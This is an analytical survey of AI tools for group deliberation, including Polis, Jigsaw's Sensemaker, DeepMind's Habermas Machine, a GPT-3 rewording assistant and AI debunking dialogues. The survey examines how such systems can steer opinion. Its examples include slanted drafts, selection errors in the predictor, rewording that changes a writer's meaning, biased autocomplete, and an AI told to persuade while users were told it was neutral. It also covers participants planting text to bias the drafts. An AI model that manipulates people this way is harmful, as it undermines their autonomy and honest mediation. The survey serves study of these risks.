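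The number of groups depends partly on the software. Polis always looks for at least two, so it can't report that everyone belongs to a single group. It also starts each calculation from the previous result, which keeps the map stable while people vote but makes the outcome depend on the order of the votes. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number matched Polis's in only 70 of 112 conversations. The recalculated number was higher in 33 and lower in nine. Neither number is necessarily right, but Polis calculates its consensus score by multiplying across groups, so a different division can produce a different list of common ground.

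Someone then has to say what the groups stand for. *Sorting a Public?*, a study of the vTaiwan data, found that the algorithm sorted opinions into pro-Uber and anti-Uber positions, although the comments were more nuanced. A participant who wanted to legalise Uber and tax it heavily would probably think neither label fit. Labels also make a map easier to use in politics, because people can praise or dismiss "the anti-Uber group" more easily than a cluster of dots.

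Participants may be able to see the map while they are still voting. The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* acknowledges this and says that observers have asked whether Polis measures opinion or builds consensus. Someone who learns that their group opposes a statement may vote against it for that reason. Hiding the results until voting ends would prevent this, but participants could no longer use them to write statements that appeal to the other groups.

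### When a language model describes the map

A map with thousands of statements is hard to read, and clustering by votes ignores their content. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe this as a limit of Polis and similar tools in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*. In 2023 Small and colleagues, from the group behind Polis, considered using language models to moderate, facilitate and summarise conversations. A model that does these jobs can influence participants through its wording, which the original system prevented.

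Bowling Green used Sensemaker, a set of tools from Google's technology incubator Jigsaw. Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation* describes the process. A language model reads the statements, proposes topics and subtopics, and sorts each statement into one or more of them. It then describes up to five themes in each subtopic. A separate calculation uses the votes to pick the statements with the clearest agreement and disagreement, ignoring any with fewer than 20 votes. The model then summarises the chosen statements. Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation* reports that 90% of the local leaders Jigsaw surveyed said they understood better what residents wanted. The leaders estimated that the report had saved them an average of 28 days of reading.

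Votes decide which statements count as common ground, so the model can't skew that selection. It has more freedom with the themes and the overview. It finds themes from the text without looking at the votes, and the overview at the top summarises only these themes, not the sections on common ground and disagreement. The Bowling Green report's highlights begin with "strong support" for expanding arts and culture. If the model wrote that line in the documented way, "strong support" describes how many people suggested such things, or how warmly, rather than how residents voted.

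Sensemaker's agreement labels can mislead in a less obvious way. It rates agreement on each subtopic as high, moderately high, moderately low or low, but only relative to the other subtopics. If people agree on nearly everything, some subtopic will still be labeled "low". Statements can also change topics when the model runs again. Jigsaw found that about 90% stay in the same topics, which would leave some 400 of the Bowling Green ideas in different ones.

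The documentation's sample code is also set to summarize by total votes. With that setting, the majority favourite, with 87.5% support, would presumably count as stronger common ground than the shared favourite, with 75%. A county could therefore collect votes with Polis, which has a score to protect small groups, and then lose that protection in the summary.

Jigsaw's main safeguard is a link from each claim about agreement or disagreement to the statements behind it. If a summary says that residents widely support better drainage along the Barren River, a reader can move the cursor over the citation to see the original statement about stormwater infrastructure and its votes, 52 in favour and none against. The reader can confirm that the statement is about drainage and that the votes favour it, and can also see that "widely" is a strong word for 52 people out of nearly 8,000.

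Links work less well for catching omissions, because someone has to go through the statements that the summary doesn't cite. Bowling Green made this possible by publishing the full data set, which anyone can sort by topic, number of votes or rate of agreement. Most residents will never do that, but a single reporter or resident who finds that a popular idea is missing can tell everyone else.

The same data can also be summarized several times. For the land-use plan, the planning commission's staff and the county's consultants have re-sorted all the votes into planning categories and used them to build a "community consensus index". A statement about saving a particular farm might go under agriculture, housing or roads, and may look like a majority view in one category and an exception in another. If each entry in the index links to the original statement and votes, the person who wrote the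 statement can find out how it was categorized.

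## The Habermas Machine, which drafts statements for a group to vote on

Polis leaves people to write any common statement themselves, whereas the Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, writes one for them. It takes a small group's private opinions on a political question, drafts a paragraph for all of them to endorse, and revises it after they criticise it. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

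The system outputs only drafts. It can't question anyone, answer an objection or tell two members different things, and its steps follow a fixed order. But a draft contains reasons as well as conclusions, so the design still allows argument, though only in a text written in the group's name that the members can vote down.

### From private opinions to a revised draft

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a procedure that takes about 15 minutes per question, usually with five people:

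1. Each member spends five minutes writing an opinion in private, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes 16 candidate statements based on these opinions.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the candidates.
4. Software combines the predicted rankings into a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has several drafts to show.
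5. The members rate and rank these drafts, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
6. Each member writes a private critique of the winning draft.
7. The system writes new drafts using the critiques, and the members rank those.
8. The members choose between the best first draft and the best revised one.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, which DeepMind introduced in 2022. The writer has 70 billion parameters, and the team trained it further on statements that earlier participants had rated highly. The predictor has only 1.4 billion. It reads one person's opinion and one candidate and produces a score r, and the team trained it so that the chance of that person preferring draft A to draft B is

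1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If A scores one point more than B, for instance, the person should prefer A about 73% of the time.

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares drafts two at a time. Suppose that five people are discussing the voting age, and that these are the predicted rankings of three drafts:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Lower it now | Try it in local elections | Keep it at 18 |
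| One | Try it in local elections | Lower it now | Keep it at 18 |
| Two | Keep it at 18 | Try it in local elections | Lower it now |

Only one person puts the local trial first, but it beats every other draft by three votes to two, so it wins. Sometimes no draft beats all the others. The method then compares chains of victories, such as A beating B and B beating C, where a chain is only as strong as its narrowest victory. A finishes above C if the strongest chain from A to C is stronger than the strongest chain from C to A. The method also keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which matters when one model writes 16 drafts.

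### What groups made of the drafts

The study collected data from 5,734 people in the UK between January and August 2023. In one experiment, 75 groups had a sixth member, picked at random, who also wrote statements for the group and earned a bonus when the group preferred those statements. Groups preferred the machine's draft to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's drafts were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the team controlled for length.

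The system did somewhat better than a motivated amateur, but the study did not compare it with professionals. A separate set of 155 judges found the machine's drafts clearer and more informative than the human drafts, and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. The article's summary also reports an advantage in perceived fairness, but the judges saw no significant difference in whether the drafts summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

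Group members' critiques improved the drafts. In the three main experiments, with 1,692 people, members chose the revised draft over the first one 64% to 68% of the time. Another experiment, with 245 people, tested whether they preferred the revised draft only because they had put more work into it. Everyone wrote critiques, but the system used them for only some of the new drafts. Groups ranked the drafts that used critiques higher than those that didn't.

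The team also tested the system with parts removed. In a 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election, meaning the predictor and the voting rule together, did the most to produce drafts that groups endorsed. Choosing well among drafts therefore helped more than writing them well. The small predictor also forecast people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger 2024 model that the team used without further training. Both models are old, and a current model might do better even without further training, but the result shows how much data on real people's rankings can help.

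If selection matters most, perhaps people could write the candidate statements and have the software only choose among them. A thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), tested something similar in a simulation with AI stand-ins for members of the Swiss parliament. Each stand-in wrote a statement, and the best-rated one won. In all three parties tested, the winning statement covered fewer of the party's factions than a central mediator's statement did. This is only weak evidence that a central writer helps, because real politicians might write better compromises than their stand-ins.

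Groups also ended up less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of members who agreed with a position minus the percentage who disagreed. A five-person group scores 20 if it splits three to two and 60 if it splits four to one. The average score rose by about eight points, equivalent to one group in five moving from a three-two split to a four-one split. In the first main experiment, the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

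The team then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. Endorsement was about as high as before, members again preferred the revised drafts, and agreement rose again. But the assembly heard no experts. Its conclusions also had no consequences, so members had little reason to bargain hard or misstate their views.

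### Whose views ended up in the text

The team measured how much weight the drafts gave each side by converting every text into a list of numbers and placing it on a line between "agree" and "disagree". Minorities made up 29% of divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first drafts. That weight rose to 0.36 in the revised drafts, about a quarter more than the minorities' share of the group.

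This probably happened because the first draft leaned towards the majority, which gave the minority more to criticise. Groups preferred the revised drafts, so most members of the majority can't have minded the changes much. But if objections change the text, people have a reason to exaggerate them, and participants had too little at stake in the study to show whether they would.

The measure is also rough. A text's position on the line correlated at 0.64 with its author's stated position, so the measure shows which side a text takes much better than the details of its reasoning.

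### Why people changed their minds

The machine never argued with anyone directly, but members said they had moved closer to the group on 30% of questions. On 60%, they said their positions hadn't changed. The shifts might have come from the drafts, the other members' views, or the quarter of an hour members had spent thinking about the question.

One control experiment bears on the last two explanations. In 75 groups, 372 people wrote opinions, then read and rated each other's opinions instead of the machine's drafts. Their level of agreement didn't change. Apparently, learning what the others think and spending time considering it aren't enough alone to make people converge.

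These groups had no critique phase, though, so they spent less time on each question and wrote only once. The experiment with human mediators had no critique phase either, and in an exploratory analysis the team found similar convergence in the rounds where the human's draft beat the machine's. People therefore probably don't need to write a critique or have an AI mediator for their views to converge. However, that analysis covers only rounds with a popular human draft, and groups that were already close to agreeing may have been easier to write for.

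In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants reflected with an AI's guidance before a group discussion, some used fixed prompts and some did neither. Opinions moved by almost the same amount from start to finish in all three conditions (0.73, 0.76 and 0.79 points), but the groups that had prepared with the AI converged most during the discussion. Reflection may make people more willing to move towards each other without making them change their minds more overall. The controls for the Habermas Machine don't rule out such an effect.

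The draft remains the most likely cause, and it could work in several ways. It might contain a compromise that nobody had considered. *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a session on compulsory voting in which the system proposed that the government raise turnout by non-coercive means, which no member had suggested. Four of the five members ended up opposing fines for people who don't vote. A draft in the group's name might also make dissenters feel out of step with the group, or it might frame the question in a way that favors one side.

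Tessler and colleagues tested whether groups in the assembly that saw more drafts on the "agree" side of their median opinion moved further towards agreement. The link was not statistically significant (p = .15), and they conclude that bias in the model doesn't explain the changes in opinion. That conclusion is too strong, because the estimated effect was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07, so an effect twice as large fits the data about as well as no effect. The test also works only if the drafts lean more in some groups than in others, so it would miss a bias that tilted every group's drafts equally.

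The revised drafts gave the minority extra weight, but people moved more often towards the majority, which is a better reason to doubt that the text simply pulled them along. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. Random changes of mind would tend to shrink majorities, which have more members to lose, so something was drawing people towards the larger side.

In the assembly, separate groups also moved the same way on five of the nine questions:

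| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for the first two and marginal for the rest. Opinions on Brexit didn't move. Tessler and colleagues interpret the common direction as a sign that deliberation helped people find shared views, and the mixture of left-wing and patriotic positions makes a simple party bias unlikely. But the assembly had no control group, so we can't tell whether the drafts caused the shifts. That would matter a great deal if someone used the results to guide policy, because a shift from 39% to 51% on asylum would turn a minority into a majority.

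An experiment could settle much of this. The predictor often gives several candidate drafts similar scores for how much a group will like them. If the system picked at random between one that leans towards "agree" and one that leans towards "disagree", any later difference in people's positions would come from the draft.

### The critics and the replies

In *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that the system turns deliberation into optimising language for agreement, when democracy also needs people to explore their conflicts. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not say deliberation should aim at consensus.

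In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues answer that common ground need not mean shared belief. A draft could set out what the group agrees and disagrees on, and serve as the agenda for a later vote or negotiation. It is also only a proposal, which people can revise or reject. This is a good answer for a future system, but the system they tested aimed for endorsement and wrote statements of what "we" believe. They concede that aiming for endorsement in a large group might produce short, bland text.

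Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence for that worry in *HABERMOLT*. They compared ten ways of turning opinions into one statement and found that none was best both at representing the participants and at giving a policymaker something to act on. AI judges scored the methods on only ten deliberations.

Isolation is the criticism that the replies leave most open. Sætra compares the participants to people in pods and points out that the study didn't measure whether they came to trust or respect each other more. In Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, the complaint is that people only produce and rate opinions while the system does the rest. Tessler and colleagues reply that privacy lets people be candid. They report surveys in which participants mostly felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure. (In the Maryland court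 mediations, by contrast, time alone with the mediator went with feeling pressured.)

They accept that trust and empathy may suffer, and say nobody knows yet whether agreements can last without them. The surveys covered members' views of the process but not of each other, so they don't address Sætra's concern. This gap seems minor for a public statement by strangers but serious for two neighbours who have to keep living next to each other.

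Critics also worry that AI text looks more neutral than it is. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg made this point in a May 2025 letter to *Science*, arguing that people may trust the system because they misunderstand design choices such as the ranking method, according to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*. Sætra fears that people who think a draft is neutral will examine it less carefully.

The 2026 paper mainly addresses the opposite problem, that people will distrust an algorithm even when it works well. It recommends explaining the system and showing members how it predicted their preferences, which would help with both problems. But it also counts the drafts' apparent impartiality as an advantage, without examining how impartial they actually are.

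People can like an AI's help even when it doesn't bring them closer together. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), 879 people in groups of three divided real money between charities, some with an AI taking part in their chat. The AI moved the allocations by up to 5.5 percentage points and didn't significantly raise consensus, but participants preferred having it. Sætra suggests testing whether people judge identical statements differently when they come from an AI. Researchers could do this by telling some groups that a person wrote a draft and others that an AI wrote the same draft.

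### Steering through the wording and the predictions

An operator who wanted a particular result could start by shaping the question. For the experiments, a language model generated 10,000 questions from 175 examples, and the researchers removed the unsuitable ones. Palomo Hernández objects that this lets an AI set the political agenda. That matters little in an experiment, but in real use whoever writes the question decides what the group can agree about.

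The wording of drafts can also be slanted without anyone intending it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine language models draft or improve social media posts on contested topics and told them to preserve the writer's meaning. All nine shifted the stance of the text on some topics, for instance towards gun control and against atheism. Groups drafting a statement have more protection than someone who clicks "improve my post", because they rank several versions and criticise the winner. But if one model wrote every version with the same slant, members can't vote for a version without that slant.

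Small shifts can add up when text passes through a model repeatedly. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe a simple form of the shift as

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν,

where x is the opinion in the original text, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), ν is the point towards which the model pulls, and m is the share of the original that survives. Suppose that m is 0.9 and ν is 1. A balanced text at 0.5 comes out at 0.55, which few people would notice.

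Tessler and colleagues propose handling 1,000 people by finding common ground first at 100 tables of ten, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. Three passes would take the same balanced text to 0.55, 0.595 and about 0.64. Votes at each level might correct some of this shift, and members could inspect the statements at every stage. But the people at the top level would start from text that had already shifted twice.

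The predictor is harder to monitor than the wording because members never see the drafts it rejects. In the voting-age example, suppose the predictor wrongly expects one of the two people who want to keep the limit at 18 to prefer lowering it now over trying it in local elections. "Lower it now" then beats both of the other drafts by three votes to two. This error about one person's second choice replaces the compromise with one side's position. Members still vote on the drafts they see, but the local trial may not be among them.

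Errors like this may not be random, and so may not even out. Tessler and colleagues warn that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. The thesis on the Swiss parliament found a gap between parties. It had AI stand-ins for lawmakers, running on GPT-4o mini, rate party press releases based on the lawmakers' past records, and compared these ratings with ones based on what the same lawmakers later said in parliament. The correlation was 0.68 for the Social Democrats but only 0.22 for the right-wing Swiss People's Party. The simulation's statements, written by GPT-5.6 Luna, covered more of a party's factions than its own press release did in 10 of 12 cases for the Social Democrats, but in 7 of 11 for the People's Party.

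Habermolt, a platform run by Low and colleagues, goes further by giving each user an AI agent that can write the user's opinion as well as rank the statements. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than those that followed an interview with the user on the topic (average similarity 0.745 against 0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, and the two groups of users may have differed, but the pattern suggests that some of the views came from the model rather than the users. A system that predicts what people think could likewise find common ground that exists mostly in its predictions.

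Tessler and colleagues suggest letting members see and correct the predictions about them. This would catch the error in the voting-age example and make it harder for an operator to falsify the rankings. It wouldn't reveal a compromise that the writing model never produced. The 2024 system did nothing to make the candidates diverse beyond rejecting exact duplicates, and offered no guarantee of representation like the one for slates of statements.

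The Swiss thesis also tested whether participants could deliberately bias the drafts, using data from a 2023 UK experiment and off-the-shelf language models as the writers. Text planted by participants could tilt the consensus statements, most of all when opinion was evenly divided, and defences reduced the effect substantially. Critiques would be an obvious place to plant such text, since they go to the system and other members never see them.

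## Assistants that suggest wording or manage turns

The Habermas Machine writes a position for the whole group. Some assistants leave every position to the participants. They might only suggest a more polite way to phrase what someone has just written, or decide whose turn it is to speak.

### Rephrasing messages about gun laws

Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, tested a wording assistant on 1,574 Americans in October 2022. They paired people who wanted stricter gun laws with people who didn't, and each pair discussed the subject by text. In about two thirds of the pairs, chosen at random, one person had an assistant built on the language model GPT-3.

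The assistant stepped in on every other turn, after the writer had drafted a message but before the partner saw it. It offered three alternatives in random order. One restated the partner's point before making the writer's own. Another validated the partner, for instance by acknowledging how much they cared about the issue. The third was more polite. The writer could send or edit any of these, or keep the original.

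Writers accepted a suggestion about two thirds of the time. Of the suggestions they accepted, 40% were polite versions, 30% were restating versions and 30% were validating versions. (The article counts 1,798 accepted suggestions but only 899 replaced messages, exactly half as many, so it may have counted each one twice. This would not change the share.) Writers rarely edited a suggestion, so in practice the assistant gave them a menu to choose from. *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the article with a longer appendix, records only nine cases of editing.

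People whose partners had the assistant rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher, on an index of feeling understood and respected, than people in chats without it. They also scored 2.5 points higher on "democratic reciprocity", a willingness to respect and listen to people who disagree with them about guns. That gain rose to about 6 points in chats long enough for four rounds of suggestions. The people using the assistant didn't rate the conversation higher, but they also showed more reciprocity. The effects had disappeared after nearly three months.

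These figures exclude chats that ended before the first suggestion would have appeared. Excluding them is fair only if the assistant didn't affect who kept talking, and the team found no sign that it did. The earlier version, which used slightly different questions, also compared everyone regardless of how long they stayed. In that comparison, the partners did about two points better on each measure, but neither difference was clearly more than chance. So the benefit is probably real, but it is small and short-lived.

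*Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* (Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen, 2025) provides some independent support. The researchers used a language model to vary the justification, tone and apparent willingness to compromise in political messages. Together, the better versions made a high-quality reply 1.6 to 2 times as likely, and the researchers found no change in political attitudes.

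### What the result on attitudes rules out

Few experiments measure both the value of an AI mediator and its effect on people's opinions. The Habermas Machine is partly meant to bring people closer together, so it is hard to tell whether a shift in their opinions shows success or steering. Argyle and colleagues defined success as opponents feeling understood, which doesn't require anyone to change their mind. Any extra change of opinion in the assisted chats would therefore have been a warning sign of steering.

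They found none. Participants answered questions about several gun policies before and after the chat, which the team combined into a single scale. If the scale runs from 0 to 100, people in chats without the assistant moved by an average of 9 points, while the assistant's users and their partners each moved by an average of 8. A rough calculation from the spread of the answers and the group sizes (521 to 530 people) suggests that the assistant is unlikely to have added more than 1.5 points to the average movement.

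But this average counts movement in either direction, so it could miss a small push in one direction. Suppose one person would have moved 10 points towards stricter laws and another 10 points towards looser ones. If the assistant pushes both 3 points towards stricter laws, they move 13 and 7 points, and the average is still 10. The push would show up mainly among people who would otherwise have barely moved.

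The data do rule out a large shift in one direction, because a group's average net shift can't exceed its average movement regardless of direction, which was 8 points. A test that tracked direction could probably detect a shift of about 2.5 points in a sample this size. The team has published its data, so someone could run that test.

Argyle and colleagues ignored the direction of opinion change because each chat had one person from each side, and they had no reason to expect everyone to shift left or right. That is reasonable for the conversations themselves, but it assumes that the model has no slant of its own, which a sceptic would most want to check.

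### A moderator that manages turns

The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform runs video discussions in small groups without a human moderator. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, the platform's developers dream of hundreds of thousands of groups deliberating at once, and training thousands of people to moderate them would be too hard.

Stanford designed the platform for Deliberative Polling, a method that James Fishkin introduced in the 1990s. A sample of the public reads balanced briefing materials, discusses them in small groups without being asked to agree, and asks experts questions. Participants answer a survey before and after this process.

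*Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (2024) describes a typical session. Participants watch a video about the controls and introduce themselves. Anyone who wants to speak joins a visible queue, and the software assigns turns. When a majority wants to move on, or time runs out, the software introduces the next topic and the arguments about it. This is the kind of fixed procedure described at the start, except that the group partly controls the timing. In the research on human mediators, structuring the agenda was one of the more successful facilitative techniques.

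Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, count more than 30,000 participants between 2018 and 2025 and list 54 deliberations with at least 100 people each. That is much more use than most experimental mediators get, though far short of hundreds of thousands of groups.

Three studies compare the Stanford platform with human moderators. The earliest, *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023), found participants about as satisfied as those at a similar in-person event, but did not assign people to the two at random. In Finland, Kimmo Grönlund and colleagues randomly assigned people to meet face to face with a human moderator, use ordinary video calls with a human moderator, or use the Stanford platform. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. A randomised study in Nepal, where the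 platform ran on audio alone, had mostly similar results.

These results are encouraging for simple software, but the human moderators were easy to match because Deliberative Polling trains them to keep their opinions to themselves. Replacing a mediator who looks for trades would lose more. The studies also had no group without a moderator, so they can't show how much the queue and the agenda add. At in-person events, people get to know each other over coffee and meals. Gelauff and colleagues acknowledge that they have not managed to reproduce this online, and better software might not fix it.

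The software seems to steer opinions about as much as a neutral person does. But in both cases the organisers choose the briefing materials and the arguments, which probably influence people more than the order of speakers does.

The platform can also affect what participants say. It privately prompts people to speak, and a prompt can suggest the argument that the group has discussed least. This helps the group consider more arguments, but the suggestions depend on who wrote the list of arguments. If the list has six arguments for a proposal and three against, a system that works through the neglected ones will bring up twice as many in favour. The other members will hear them from a fellow participant and may not know that the software suggested them. Showing the prompts to everyone would solve this, but it would single out the quiet members, which the private messages are meant to avoid.

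### When politer wording changes the meaning

In the gun experiment, the team instructed GPT-3 to keep each message consistent with the writer's intent and add no information. To check this, the team sorted messages by topic and found that the suggestions covered the same topics as the originals. This is a weak test because a reworded message can stay on topic but no longer make the writer's point.

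In some of the examples in the earlier version of the article, the suggested wording changed what the writer had said. One participant replied that "we still check backgrounds", which became a claim in the polite version that the checks were "pretty thorough". Another argued that mentally unstable people are usually stable enough to get a gun. The validating version opened with agreement that such people shouldn't have guns, which the writer hadn't expressed, and then changed the claim to one about "mentally stable people".

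The model may have learned this habit from its instructions, which included sample conversations to imitate. In one, an opponent of gun control points out that owners already have to register their guns. The sample rephrasing has the opponent call it "important" that the law requires registration, which turns a factual correction into support for a policy the speaker may well dislike.

Models newer than GPT-3 make fewer mistakes of this sort, but Tsirtsis and colleagues found that they still shift the stance of some posts.

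Changes like these complicate the good results. If an assistant adds concessions, the partner may come to respect a view that the writer doesn't hold. That may do little harm in one chat between strangers, but in a negotiation it could cost somebody money. Suppose the client in the dispute over the unpaid bill writes, "I won't pay more than $25,000", but sends the assistant's version, "I'd find it difficult to pay more than $25,000". The supplier would reasonably conclude that the client will pay more.

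Writers see the new wording before sending it, so they should catch the worst errors. But participants accepted two thirds of the suggestions and edited almost none, so they probably weren't checking every word. They also didn't know the suggestions came from AI, because neither the consent form nor the tutorial mentioned it.

*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports that AI help can also distort how readers see a writer and the writer's opinions. The gun experiment measured whether partners felt understood but didn't test whether they had understood the writer's position correctly, so it can't show how often this distortion occurred.

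### Writing assistants that take a side

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to argue that it is good, and others had one set up to argue that it is bad. The side the assistant argued influenced both what people wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

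Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, confirmed this in two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about public issues while an assistant suggested biased completions, and their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing in education and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Mor Naaman, who co-wrote both studies, told Science News that few people realise it is happening.

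Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports the shift as about half a point on a scale from one to five, which is an eighth of the range, or 12.5 points out of 100. A shift of that size in one direction would have shown up in the gun experiment, where people moved by only 8 points on average in both directions.

Particle.news also reports that people's views shifted even when they didn't accept the suggested text, and that warnings about possible bias made little difference. Argyle and colleagues argue that their assistant respects users' agency because users can always keep their own words. But if reading a suggestion can change people's views, being free to reject it gives them less control over those views than over the messages they send.

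Several differences may explain why the gun experiment found no such effect. Most obviously, nobody told its assistant to favour a side. Timing probably matters too, because autocomplete offers text while people are still working out what to say. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people using an opinionated autocomplete assistant stopped drawing ideas from memory and instead evaluated and built on the AI's. Argyle's participants wrote a complete message before they saw any alternatives. They were also talking to someone who disagreed with them and could answer back, whereas people in the autocomplete studies wrote alone.

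A designer can copy the timing and the setting, but whether the assistant favours a side depends on the operator. No experiment here has combined Argyle's format with a biased model, though it would be simple to do. Researchers could run the same chats about guns with an assistant that adds small concessions to one side's messages and only makes the other side's more polite. They would then measure how far opinions moved and in which direction.

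An operator could do the same thing outside the laboratory, and the people in the chat would have trouble noticing. The partner never sees the original message. The writer sees both versions, but only of their own messages, and each concession looks like politeness. To detect the bias, someone would have to compare many pairs of original and suggested messages and count which side conceded more. A mediator that offers rewording could keep those pairs, with the users' consent, for an outside auditor to examine.

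## Telling an AI to inform rather than persuade

Since a slanted writing assistant can change people's opinions without their noticing, a designer might prefer a mediator that only supplies facts. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) came closest to testing whether informing people works as well as trying to persuade them. The researchers recruited 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Some talked to an AI instructed to change their minds, and others to the same AI instructed to inform them. A 2024 study had already found that such conversations weaken conspiracy beliefs by an unusually large amount, and the team wanted to know why.

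### Removing one ingredient at a time

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their reasons. A language model restated the belief in one sentence, and the participant rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The participant then exchanged three rounds of messages with the AI and rated the sentence again. In the standard version, the AI was instructed to persuade the person to give up the theory, although participants were told it was neutral.

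The first study had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4. Most of the other versions changed one feature of the conversation:

| What the team changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (standard dialogue) | 10.9 |
| AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI had instructions to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants expected a debate with the AI | 11.9 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
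| AI could not use facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. That AI still said the theory was false, but it had to rely on stories and sympathy. In conversations about 9/11, for example, it asked people to think of the victims and first responders. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

The second study, with 903 participants and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether the conversation itself mattered. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the full dialogue and by 11.8 after a single message that answered the person's own reasons. It fell by 1.4 points among people who had chatted with the AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. After subtracting that 1.4-point drop from both results, the single message had about 79% of the full dialogue's effect, with a plausible range from 58%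 to just over 100%.

This is encouraging in one way for a mediator limited to evidence, because it shows that facts can shift even firm mistaken beliefs. Participants in the first study began about 82% sure of their theories. The lawyers in the negligence case were also mistaken when they overestimated their chances of winning in court. A mediator that showed each of them how similar cases had ended might do much of what an evaluative mediator does.

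But the AI told to inform changed people's views about as much as the AI told to persuade, so an operator who wanted to change people's minds would apparently lose little by deleting the instruction to persuade. Telling people the AI's aim didn't clearly weaken the effect either. Similarly, the human mediators in Wall's studies could announce that they would press the parties and still settle most cases.

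### What the instruction left in place

Only 127 people in the first study talked to the informing AI, so the study could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect. The results are consistent with the informing AI being between about 4 points less effective and 5 points more effective than the standard version. Informing therefore probably keeps at least two thirds of the influence, but may not keep all of it.

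The AI's task was also still close to advocacy, even though the prompt didn't tell it to persuade anyone. It had to describe the key evidence, explain why the claims were true or false, and say what this implied about the theory as a whole. The prompt called the belief a conspiracy theory, which hints at the expected verdict. An AI given these instructions will normally write a reasoned case against the theory. The study shows that dropping the goal of persuasion makes little difference, but it didn't test an AI that sets out the evidence on both sides and leaves the verdict to the reader.

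Costello and colleagues also had a language model rate the AI's opening messages for 16 persuasive techniques. The informing AI rebutted people's claims with evidence about as much as the standard one, but it did much less to build rapport. Across the versions, belief fell further when the AI used more evidence or cited more credible sources and experts. Rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy were not linked to larger drops in belief.

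These are correlations, but they matter for a cited-evidence rule, which would leave a mediator with the two techniques associated with the largest changes in belief and require one of them, citing sources. Sources let people check a claim, but they also seem to make it more convincing to the many people who won't check it.

Losing rapport could be a real drawback. Rapport didn't seem to matter for correcting beliefs, but building trust did help human mediators settle cases. A designer who tells an AI mediator to stick to the facts may get one that is just as influential but less able to calm people down. The prompt could ask for courtesy separately, though nobody has tested that combination here.

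Conspiracy theories are also unusually easy to rebut with evidence. The AI's training data includes a great deal about the moon landings and the collapse of the Twin Towers, and on most such topics the evidence strongly favors one side. In a dispute over whether a supplier finished a job, the AI could cite contract law and typical awards, but its training data would not cover the job itself, so it would depend on what the two sides told it about whether the work was finished.

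### Evidence for whichever side the operator picks

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that evidence works for political positions of many kinds. Its influence would be easier to accept if it worked only in favour of true conclusions. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK each discussed one of 707 political issues, chosen to balance left and right, with one of 19 language models. The researchers picked a position in advance and instructed the model to move the person towards it.

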